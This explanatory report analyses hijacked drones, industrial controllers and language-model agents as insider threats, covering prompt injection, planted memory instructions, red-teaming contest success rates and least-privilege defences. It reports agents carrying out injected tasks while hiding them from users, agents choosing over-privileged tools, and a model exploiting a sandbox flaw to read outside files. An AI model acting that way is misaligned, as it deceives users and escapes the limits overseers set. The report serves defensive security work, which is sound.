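# Hijacked autonomous systems as insider threats: which controls still work

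## What it means for an autonomous system to become an insider

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include drones, industrial controllers that open valves and run pumps, and the software agents that companies build on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which can answer questions and operate other software). To do its work, such a system needs authority, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a physical connection to a motor. An attacker who takes over the system gains that authority.

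PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, is a simple example. It receives commands in a message format called MAVLink, which by default does not require proof of who sent a message. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, anyone who can reach a drone's MAVLink connection can therefore send it any message. The autopilot carries out a correctly formed command whether it comes from the owner or a stranger. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency's advisory on the same flaw, lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as the sectors concerned. When the agency published the advisory on 31 March, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

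The remedy is message signing. The sender adds a code computed with a secret key, and the autopilot rejects any message that lacks one. Owners should enable signing, but it only establishes that the sender holds the key. An attacker who has stolen the key or taken over the operator's terminal can send signed orders, and the drone will obey them. Anyone who has to secure a drone, a plant or a software agent therefore needs to know which controls still limit the damage when an attacker is giving valid orders.

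### Control channel, hijack and insider

A control channel is any path by which a system receives the instructions it obeys, such as a radio link or an operator's terminal. Owners tend to undercount these channels. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit for the US Congress, reported that the Pentagon's testing office regards any exchange of information as a potential access point for an adversary. Even a machine with no network connection may take in data from a USB stick or a disc.

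A hijack is a takeover that makes a system act for an attacker while the system keeps its own credentials and authority. Jamming a drone's radio until the drone crashes is an attack but not a hijack, because the drone never acts for the attacker. Copying an agent's password and logging in from another computer is not a hijack either, though it may lead to one.

The US Department of Defense's terms for people who might attack a weapon system are a useful starting point for defining "insider". An insider has authorisation to use the system, such as a username and password, and physical access to all or part of it. A near-sider, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship, has physical access but no authorisation. A remote user has neither. Defences that work against one group can fail against another. One weapon system in the GAO audit, for example, kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

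The department wrote these definitions for people, but a hijack also involves a machine. The attacker may well be a remote user, with no account and no access to the site. The hijacked machine is an insider by any reasonable reading, because its key is valid and it is already inside the fence. A hijack therefore gives a remote user an insider's position. Software agents have no physical body to place inside a fence, so "insider" here means someone or something that is authorised to use a system and whose harmful actions look like permitted ones.

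That position also exposes whatever the system is connected to. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on how an attacker might use one compromised drone against the rest of its fleet or the control station. These other machines already communicate with the drone and, to some degree, trust it.

### Three kinds of compromise

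Attackers can hijack a system by sending it valid commands, falsifying what it reads or senses, or taking over its onboard software. A defence against one of these may do nothing against the others.

An attacker who can send valid commands can misuse a system that is working as its designers intended. The PX4 flaw and a stolen signing key both make this possible. Stronger sender authentication helps unless the attacker has the sender's credentials.

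An attacker who uses deception feeds the system false information and leaves its commands unchanged. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, describes Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad that broadcast counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. A drone's receiver treats the stronger, false signal as genuine, so the drone computes the wrong position and flies a path its operator never chose. By Lithuania's account, this is how Ukrainian strike drones have ended up in NATO airspace. One hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026, and twelve days later a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia. Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters that month, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. Signing the operator's commands would not have helped, because nobody forged them. Deception usually gives the attacker less precise control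 than a command link would, but a drone carrying explosives can do harm without precise steering.

Control of the onboard software is the most serious of these, because the attacker can then change the rules the software enforces, such as speed limits and boundaries, and alter its logs. A lesser compromise can also lead to this level of control. For example, an unsigned PX4 connection does not check who sent a message, and one of the messages it accepts opens direct access to the drone's computer, which can give an attacker full control of the machine.

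It is often hard to tell from the outside which kind of compromise has occurred. Ukraine's special operations command announced that its operators had taken control of a Russian Takhion reconnaissance drone and landed it in good condition, according to Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region*. The announcement mentioned an electronic warfare system but gave no other details of the method, so either forged commands or false navigation signals could explain the capture. The drone's Russian owners may not have known either, which is a reason to build defences that work before anyone has diagnosed the attack.

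Commands and deception are harder to separate in language-model agents, because false input can also work as a command. A drone receives its orders over one link and its position over another, so an engineer can protect them separately. An agent receives both its instructions and its data as text, which the model processes together. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

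Agents cannot simply ignore every instruction that did not come from their user, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool, and that documentation changes what the agent does. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent finds that the entry depends on another one and summarises both, which is what the user would have wanted. It adjusted its task because of something it read, and a prompt injection works through the same mechanism. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a helpful adjustment and an injection differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish the origin. A web browser loads most scripts from an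 explicit address and confines them by fixed rules, but agents have no dependable equivalent of either safeguard.

Defenders therefore have many more control channels to account for. A drone might have two or three, while an agent that reads email has one for every person who can write to it.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists had a name for part of this problem, the confused deputy, well before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988 by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. By Hardy's account, the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let each user name a file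 to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the request, and the billing records were lost.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who had given it the special permission. It "serves two masters", in Hardy's phrase, and had no way to specify which one's authority it was using for a given file. Hardy found problems with each of the obvious repairs. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who had a legitimate reason to write there. The staff did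 add a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks, and proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

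An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy too. Its user gave it access to a mailbox, and it uses that access to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a security company, predicts that agents on the web will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the solution. Capabilities would help only in part. Hardy's attacker wanted a file that the attacker had no right to touch, but an injected instruction may require only the mailbox access that the user properly gave the agent.

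### Comparison with a human insider

Organisations have long experience with employees who steal or sabotage, but only some of their methods for handling such employees also work on machines.

Vetting does not transfer well to autonomous systems. An employer checks a person's history because past conduct helps predict future conduct. A drone's test record shows how it behaves under its owner's orders, which a hijack replaces. The closest equivalent for a language model is to measure how often it resists prompt injection. This is worth doing, but it gives only a success rate. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit the one per cent of cases in which a 99 per cent reliable check fails.

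Punishment can't deter a machine, which has no job or liberty to lose, but it may deter the attacker if someone can find them. A machine also has no loyalty. A bribed clerk can reconsider or report the bribe, whereas an autopilot executes any message it has accepted. Developers do train language models to refuse harmful requests, which is the closest equivalent to a conscience in these systems. This training gives little protection when the harmful step looks like routine work, such as forwarding a file or changing a delivery address.

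Limits on access work as well against a hijacked agent as against a human insider, because they don't depend on the insider's motives. Neither a clerk nor an agent can empty a vault without the key. Separation of duties, the rule that no single person may complete a sensitive action alone, still works only if the two parties don't share a control channel. If one agent proposes a payment and a second approves it after both read the same malicious email, the attacker may have hijacked both with one message.

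Monitoring designed for human insiders can also be used on agents, with adjustments. A sponsored post on the site of ISACA, an association for information-security and audit professionals, notes that security programmes assume that people keep fairly predictable hours, stay within known roles and can explain themselves when asked. Agents run continuously and often act with the permissions of the employee who uses them. When an agent has no identity of its own, the logs may not show whether the person or the agent took an action. The post's sponsor has an interest in the subject, but the point about identity is sound, and any organisation can easily check it in its own logs.

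Speed and ease of copying make a hijacked machine a worse threat than a human insider. An agent can finish a damaging series of actions before anyone opens the log, and a method that works on one machine generally works on every machine running the same software, whereas a spy has to recruit employees one at a time. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the engineer Sammy Azdoufal, trying to steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller, extracted the security token that proved he owned it. DJI's servers accepted the token as proof of ownership for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their cameras and microphones. Azdoufal reported the flaw, and DJI has reportedly fixed it, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026).

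Machines are in some ways easier to defend against than employees. An owner can record everything a machine does without invading its privacy, and can give it far narrower permissions than an employee would accept.

### Whether "insider" is the right word

Some security specialists think the vocabulary makes an old problem sound new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, takes this view: agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The vacuum cleaners are a good case for it. DJI's servers failed to check which device a token belonged to, the repair was to check, and calling the vacuums insiders would have added nothing. The word can also mislead. It suggests a motive, and an investigator who looks for a disloyal machine may overlook the email that gave it its orders. (A system that does harm with no attacker involved is a separate problem,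 even if some of the same controls apply.)

The objection is right that much of the remedy is stricter access control, but it is less convincing about the diagnosis. At Tymshare, the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. The same holds when an agent sends mail from its own account on a stranger's instruction, or when a drone obeys an order signed with a stolen key. No access check failed in these cases, so there is none to repair. "Insider" is a reasonable word for such a system, provided it describes the system's position and not its character. The term also makes clear that defenders cannot rely on passwords, signatures and firewalls, because the hijacked system passes them legitimately.

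### The test for a control

The rest of the analysis tests whether each control still works if the attacker issues every command and the system obeys. These commands include those that would switch the control off, any text an agent reads, and, if the attacker controls the onboard software, anything that software can do. A control that relies on the system's own sensors must also work when their readings are false.

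Message signing is worth having because it makes a hijack less likely, but it does nothing after one. An instruction never to send customer records outside the company also fails after a hijack, because the attacker is now writing the agent's instructions. A mail server that blocks such records from going to outside addresses can still work, provided it detects them reliably and the agent's account cannot change the server's settings. The agent can still do harm even then, because the attacker can do anything the server allows.

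## Working out how control could be taken and what the attacker would gain

Before choosing controls, the owner of an autonomous system needs to know how an attacker could take it over and how much harm that would cause. For most systems, the owner can learn enough about both from a three-step inventory.

1. List every path that can carry instructions to the system. For each path, write down who can put something into it and what proof of identity the system demands. Include paths that people seldom use, such as software updates, maintenance laptops and spare equipment in a contractor's van, as well as any sensor reading or document that changes what the system does.
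2. List every action the system is able to take. Work from its permissions and wiring, because a job description leaves out the abilities that nobody meant it to use. Changing its own settings, silencing an alarm and deleting a log all count as actions.
3. For each path, assume that an attacker controls it completely, and trace the worst result that any combination of the listed actions could produce. Note who would notice, and how soon.

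The third step judges each path to takeover by its worst result and deliberately ignores how likely it is, so paths that could cause only a nuisance can be left until later. Likelihood depends on who is interested in the system and how skilled they are, and the owner can't observe either. But the owner can read the design to work out the worst result, and can change the design to limit it.

### A surveillance drone

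Suppose a police force flies a camera drone over public events. The obvious way to take control of it is through the radio link to the pilot. An attacker could also use the pilot's control station, the flight plan loaded before take-off, the manufacturer's software updates, the service port or the satellite-navigation signal. If the drone can follow a vehicle by itself, the attacker could also use its camera, because whatever appears in front of the lens changes where the drone flies.

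The drone can fly, hover, land, aim its camera, and record and transmit video. It can also accept new height and speed limits, and this capability belongs on the second list even if no pilot has ever used it.

An attacker with the radio link could fly this one drone into the crowd, or land it somewhere quiet and keep the recordings. False satellite positions could push it off course, but with less precision. Taking over the control station would be worse, because it may command several drones and the attacker could show the pilot a normal picture in the meantime. Taking over the update server would be worst, because it reaches every drone of that model and the attacker's changes would survive a restart. The radio link may therefore be only the third most important path to secure, even if the owner thinks of it first.

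### A pumping station

A sewage pumping station pumps waste water from a collecting well towards a treatment works. A small controller starts the pumps when the well fills and stops them when it empties. Instructions can reach the controller from the control room, the on-site panel, an engineer's laptop and the supplier's remote connection. An attacker could also tamper with the level sensor, since a false reading can start or stop a pump.

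The worst result here requires an attacker to stop the pumps and suppress the alarm. If the attacker only stops the pumps, the rising level sets off the alarm and someone drives out to look. If the alarm is suppressed too, the well overflows and the first warning may be the smell. A path that permits both actions deserves the most attention. In the Australian district of Maroochy Shire, a radio network permitted both.

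In 2000 the Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland ran 142 pumping stations, whose controllers exchanged radio messages with two monitoring computers. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed the system. Vitek Boden, the contractor's site supervisor on the project for about two years, resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job. The council turned him down in January.

*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, lists the equipment Boden used: a controller of the type fitted in every station, a laptop with the contractor's configuration software, and a two-way radio tuned to the network's frequencies. Serial numbers tied the controller and the radio to Hunter Watertech. With this equipment in his car, he could send messages that appeared to come from one of the council's stations. According to Abrams and Weiss, he made at least 46 trips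 between 28 February and 23 April.

The false commands looked to the operators like faults in a new system, and the council suspected a bad installation. Some pumps stopped when they should have been running, and others ran without a break. Alarms went off for no reason or failed to reach the central computer, and stations dropped out of contact. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction of the attack for the US Department of Energy, the engineers could see little beyond messages such as "pump running" because the system kept no log of its commands. They added logging in early February.

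The messages causing the trouble seemed to come from station 14. An investigator went there, found the station working and untouched, and changed its number to 3. After that, any message signed "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he caught the intruder on the network and briefly blocked it, but the intruder switched to another station's number and shut the investigator's computer out for a short time.

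Idaho National Laboratory treats that day as when the engineers understood they were under attack, nearly two months after the first faults in late January. Boden's convictions cover acts from about 28 February onwards, so some of the earlier faults may have been genuine malfunctions. Even counting from late February, the engineers took two and a half weeks to discover the attack.

The attack continued after the engineers discovered it. The central computer lost control of parts of the network, and the council sent workers out to run pumps by hand. On 26 March, ten days after the discovery, a station overflowed and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The sewage fouled more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. Marine life died, and the water in the creek turned black.

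The intrusions went on for another four weeks. On the evening of 23 April someone disabled the alarms at four stations, and at about 10 p.m. police stopped Boden's car and found the equipment. Abrams and Weiss describe the stop in one place as a lucky traffic check, but according to the court evidence they summarise, Boden was already under surveillance. The number of faults did not return to normal until October. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000. Queensland Judgments, the state's online record of court decisions, lists 30 convictions and a two-year prison sentence. An appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but did not change the sentence.

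Boden had never worked for the council, so a list of its employees would not have included him. An inventory of paths would have included the contractor's spare controllers and laptops, and who held them. Idaho National Laboratory counts the missing equipment among the earliest signs anyone could have noticed. The inventory would also have shown that nobody could tell a false command from a broken pump, because no record of commands existed. Years later, the Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure* (2016–17) still named trusted insiders among the threats to the state's water systems. It also remarked that organisations commonly secure their financial systems but do not always secure the computers that run their plant.

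### An email assistant

An email assistant is a software agent that reads a person's mail and acts on it. Its first list, the longest of the three, includes the user's requests, the developer's standing instructions, and every incoming message, attachment, calendar invitation, shared document and web page that the agent may open. Most of these can reach the agent without any proof of who wrote them.

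An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's own notes. Many agents save files about the user's preferences and read them at the start of each session, so an instruction saved there can take effect days later. In tests for *Bad Memory* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 detected a planted rule that promoted a particular brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule was therefore still there in later sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction from one file to another without identifying it as malicious. If the owner clears the inbox after a hijack but not the memory files, any instructions left in those files can hijack the agent again.

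The second list consists of searching the mailbox, sending, forwarding, deleting, marking as read, and accepting meetings. These actions are dangerous in combination, even though none looks dangerous alone. A stranger's email can make the agent find a login code and forward it to the attacker, who can then enter the user's other accounts. The agent can do as much harm less visibly by marking a message about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the morning summary.

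The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. An agent with all three can leak whatever it can read, and the email assistant has all three by design. *AI Agents Are Under Attack* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Lumenova AI, applies the trifecta to corporate agents. Checking for it is a quick way to spot the worst combinations, but it is less useful for harm that involves no leak, such as the missed deadline, so it can't replace the full trace.

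### How often attackers hijack language-model agents

The inventory assumes that a takeover succeeds. Five tests from 2025 and 2026 give a fair picture of how often attempts to take over language-model agents do succeed.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) is the oldest. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave an agent legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces and planted malicious instructions in the material the agent had to read. CAISI and British testers wrote new attacks for the particular model and tried them on tasks they had not practised on.

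*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and US and UK government institutes. Entrants competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Seven scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the reply.

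The remaining figures come from developers and benchmarks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the system card in which Anthropic reports its safety tests of Claude Fable 5. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, tests models from several companies against prepared attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with ten others, using one fixed message in which the attacker poses as the user.

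| Test | Attack | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | New attacks written for the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 81% (11% with the best older attack) |
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Digital Applied, June 2026 | Attacks that adapt, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, coding tasks | 0.41% and 2.09% |
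| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Prepared attacks | Several model families, including small and older models | 19.6% on average |
| Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message, 949 and 560 attacked runs per model | 11 open-weight models | 0% to 45.4% |

These percentages measure different things, so the table should not be read as a trend. The contest's rates are low partly because they include every entrant's failed experiments and because of the rule about concealment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst score, carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. But entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages few real attackers would have. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

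A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the contest, 0.5 per cent, or one successful attack for every 200 attempts, and anyone can send an email assistant that many messages. Entrants still hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and never levelled off. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, its account of the contest, stresses that every model was hijacked at least once.

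In CAISI's earlier tests of five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a single try and 80 per cent of the time when the testers made 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80 per cent presumably because the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time and gave way to others almost at once. The rate for each harmful action is therefore more useful to an owner than the average. One of the five tasks was sending a harmless email, and another was running a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the whole computer. Attacks on the second task succeeded often, but an average that combines it with the email task doesn't show how often.

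Some models are much easier to hijack than others, so owners need figures for the exact version they run. A model's general ability and its developer are both poor guides. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to hijacking, and that link could be due to chance. CAISI found in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. But results also differed between DeepSeek's own models in Reflection AI's test a year later. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the planted message in 17.9 per cent of runs in one of the two simulated settings, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, never did.

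Newer models from the leading developers seem to resist better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and that attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded about a fifth as often as attacks on its predecessor. Simple measures also help. Reflection AI added a few lines to the agent's standing instructions telling it to treat anything it reads as data, and the attack success rate for the most vulnerable model fell from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent in one setting. This is worth doing, although the attack was not adapted to the new instructions, and fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. It is still sensible to record in the inventory, beside "incoming email", that a determined attacker will get through.

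Users who judge an agent by whether it finishes their work may not notice that it has also carried out an attacker's task. Reflection AI graded the two tasks separately because an agent can complete both in the same run. In one setting, its model, Beam, finished about 87 per cent of its ordinary tasks whether or not an attack was present.

Hijacks also happen outside tests. In August 2025 someone slipped malicious code into Nx, a tool that many programmers use to build software. On machines with an AI coding agent installed, the code used the agent to search for files worth stealing, such as passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The stolen data then appeared publicly on the victims' own GitHub accounts. Two months earlier Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant. A single incoming email could have caused Copilot to pass on internal company data, though Microsoft said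 the flaw had affected no customers.

### The attacker also gains the agent's skill

An attacker who steals a controller needs to understand the plant to use it well. Witnesses at Boden's trial said that the intruder knew the sewage system in more detail than even the council's technical staff probably did. An attacker who hijacks a capable agent needs much less expertise, because the agent can work out the steps towards a goal by itself. In the Nx case, for example, the thieves did not need to know where each victim kept their passwords.

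Network attacks give the clearest measure of that skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in breaking through them. Its tests start with the attacker already having some access to the network, which most outsiders would lack but a hijacked agent would have. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, according to AISI. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

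AISI acknowledges that those networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for triggering alerts. The lack of defenders matters when applying the results to a hijacked agent, because an attack that leaves dozens of traces may succeed on these networks but fail where people are monitoring for intrusions.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran another set of tests that uses real software and hardware. In its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 39 per cent success rate on challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved a challenge rated elite. On long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27 per cent.

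A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to carry out an obvious break-in, but it may not refuse one whose steps look like routine administration. An attacker who wanted only a model's skills could rent or download one. Hijacking a deployed model also gives the attacker access inside the owner's network with valid credentials, and the owner pays to run it.

For a highly capable agent, the second list in the inventory should therefore also include actions that the agent has no permission to take but could find a way to take. Anthropic reports that during external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. OpenAI describes more dangerous abilities in its definition of "Critical", its highest cyber-risk level. A model reaches that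 level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level. If an email assistant runs on a model of this kind, its owner can't assume that the assistant could do only the harm that the mail system's permissions allow.

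### Autonomy in weapons

Weapons raise the same question with higher stakes, because whoever controls a system that selects targets can use that ability. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard argues that autonomy multiplies the effect of a takeover. Vignard calls a flaw that allows a takeover a "gateway", because it gives the attacker the weapon's capacity to process information and perhaps to make decisions. An attacker has to steer a remotely piloted weapon for as long as the attack lasts, but an autonomous one can carry on by itself after a single successful intrusion, against civilians or the side that launched it.

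Several features of these weapons add to the harm. Every weapon of a class may run the same code and so share the same flaw. After one attack, an armed force might have to ground the whole class while it investigated. Operators are further from the weapon and interact with it less, so a compromise can go unnoticed for longer. A weapon that is out of contact is hard to check, repair or recall, and a long deployment gives an adversary more time to find a way in. Vignard also points out that learning systems sometimes do surprising things when they are working properly. Operators who get used to this lose one of their few clues that something is wrong. Maroochy's engineers similarly mistook an attack for faults in a new installation.

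Vignard mentions a serious counterargument only in a footnote. Some people hold that armed forces need more autonomous weapons to make their arsenals more resilient, because an enemy can jam communications. The argument extends to hijacking. A weapon that receives no radio signals in flight cannot be controlled by a forged radio command, so greater autonomy removes a path from the first list, and that path is one of the most exposed for a remotely piloted drone.

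Cutting the link leaves the other paths open to an attacker. Someone still loads the mission before launch, suppliers still provide the software, and the weapon still acts on sensor data. Vignard gives the example of a road sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, and a weapon that recognises targets by their appearance can be deceived in a similar way. Without the link, the owner also cannot see that something is wrong and call the weapon back.

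Which argument is stronger depends largely on how long the weapon operates alone. A drone that flies the last few minutes to a fixed target without a radio link gives an attacker little time and few ways to interfere, provided its software was sound at launch. A drone that waits over an area for hours and chooses its own targets gives an attacker much more time and many more ways to interfere, and its owner may not discover the hijack until it hits the wrong target.

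## Reducing what the system is allowed to do

An owner who cannot rule out a hijack can still limit the authority an attacker would gain from it. This applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires.

Limits on what an agent is allowed to do can still work after it is hijacked, provided it cannot change its own permissions. If its account can edit those permissions, the agent effectively has every permission it could add.

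Most organisations grant far more permissions than they need to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 per cent had more authority than necessary. Excess permissions persist because their holders rarely use them, so they go unnoticed until an attacker finds them. Agents add to the problem when they choose between tools. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 language-model agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

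### Counting the possible leaks

If an office assistant can read only the 20 documents for its current project and write only to 3 colleagues, there are 20 × 3 = 60 possible leaks, counting each pairing of a document with a recipient as one. If it can read 10,000 documents and write to anyone, the number of possible leaks has no fixed limit. Even restricting that assistant to 1,000 known contacts would leave 10 million.

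A person could review 60 pairs in an afternoon. Most would probably be harmless because the colleague is already allowed to read the document. An attacker who wanted the documents would also need access to one of the three mailboxes.

The count doesn't measure harm. One of the 20 documents may be the payroll, and a single message could carry all of them. The count is also correct only if email is the assistant's only way to send anything out. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can send text to a website's owner by putting the text in the address it requests.

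### Setting the limits

Permission to use a tool often allows more than the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting when an agent may use a tool, what it may enter, how much data comes back and what it may pass on to other agents. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise today's unread messages. The assistant needs a tool for reading mail but not one for sending it. The reading tool should accept only today's date and remove login codes and account numbers from what it returns. If the assistant gives a message to a second agent for translation, that agent should receive the message but no access to the mailbox.

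A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. For example, an agent could deliver a report to a colleague by sending one email or sharing one folder. Neither permission includes the other, but sharing the folder also exposes anything added to it later. The paper recommends showing such alternatives to the person who approves the permission.

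Drones and industrial controllers have permissions too. A drone has to accept steering and landing commands over its flight link, but its owner can allow the command that opens direct access to its computer only through the service port. A pumping station's controller has to report its own water level but doesn't need to send messages under another station's number. A contractor's laptop may need to read a plant's settings every month but change them only once a year.

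Every agent should have its own credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, and call it the unit of accountability. An agent that logs in as an employee is not a separate principal, so its owner cannot give it less authority than the employee has, or revoke its access without locking the employee out. If several agents share one key, an attacker who hijacks any of them gains the permissions of all of them.

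Access to backups should require credentials that no working agent holds. Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that if agents can alter both the data and the backups, restoring the system may fail or bring the malicious instructions back.

**Expiry.** Permissions should end with the task. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks an agent in November can still use access it received for a project in March. Besides helping to stop a system, expiry shortens the period in which a hijack is useful. It achieves little if the agent can renew its own permissions.

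**Limits on rate and value.** Some tasks, such as paying invoices, need a permission that is dangerous even when it is narrow. Suppose a bank accepts payments of up to €200 from an agent, allows five a day, and lets the permission expire after three days. An attacker who hijacks the agent on the first morning can steal at most 200 × 5 × 3 = €3,000. The bank has to count payments across all the agent's sessions, or each new session would reset the limit. Such limits work when harm accumulates, as it does with money stolen or litres of a chemical dispensed. They help much less when a single action does all the damage, such as sending an email that reveals a planned merger.

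Tight limits will sometimes block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. An owner who ignores these problems may soon face requests to switch the limits off.

### The NGC2 memo

An early version of the US Army's new command software lacked even basic limits. The software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype, with partners including the data company Palantir. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer, signed an internal memo on NGC2's security. Pomerleau made its contents public in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

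Chiulli wrote in the memo that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that no log recorded what users did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli advised treating the platform as a very high risk because an adversary could likely gain lasting access undetected.

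In such a system, an attacker needs to hijack only one account, and any account will do. Without a log, investigators could not tell afterwards what the attacker had read.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped identify and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, later said the company had switched on existing features of its Lattice software that the first prototype had not used, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. Luckey also alleged that the leak was in bad faith. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to raising such problems in a memo and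 said people should discuss them directly.

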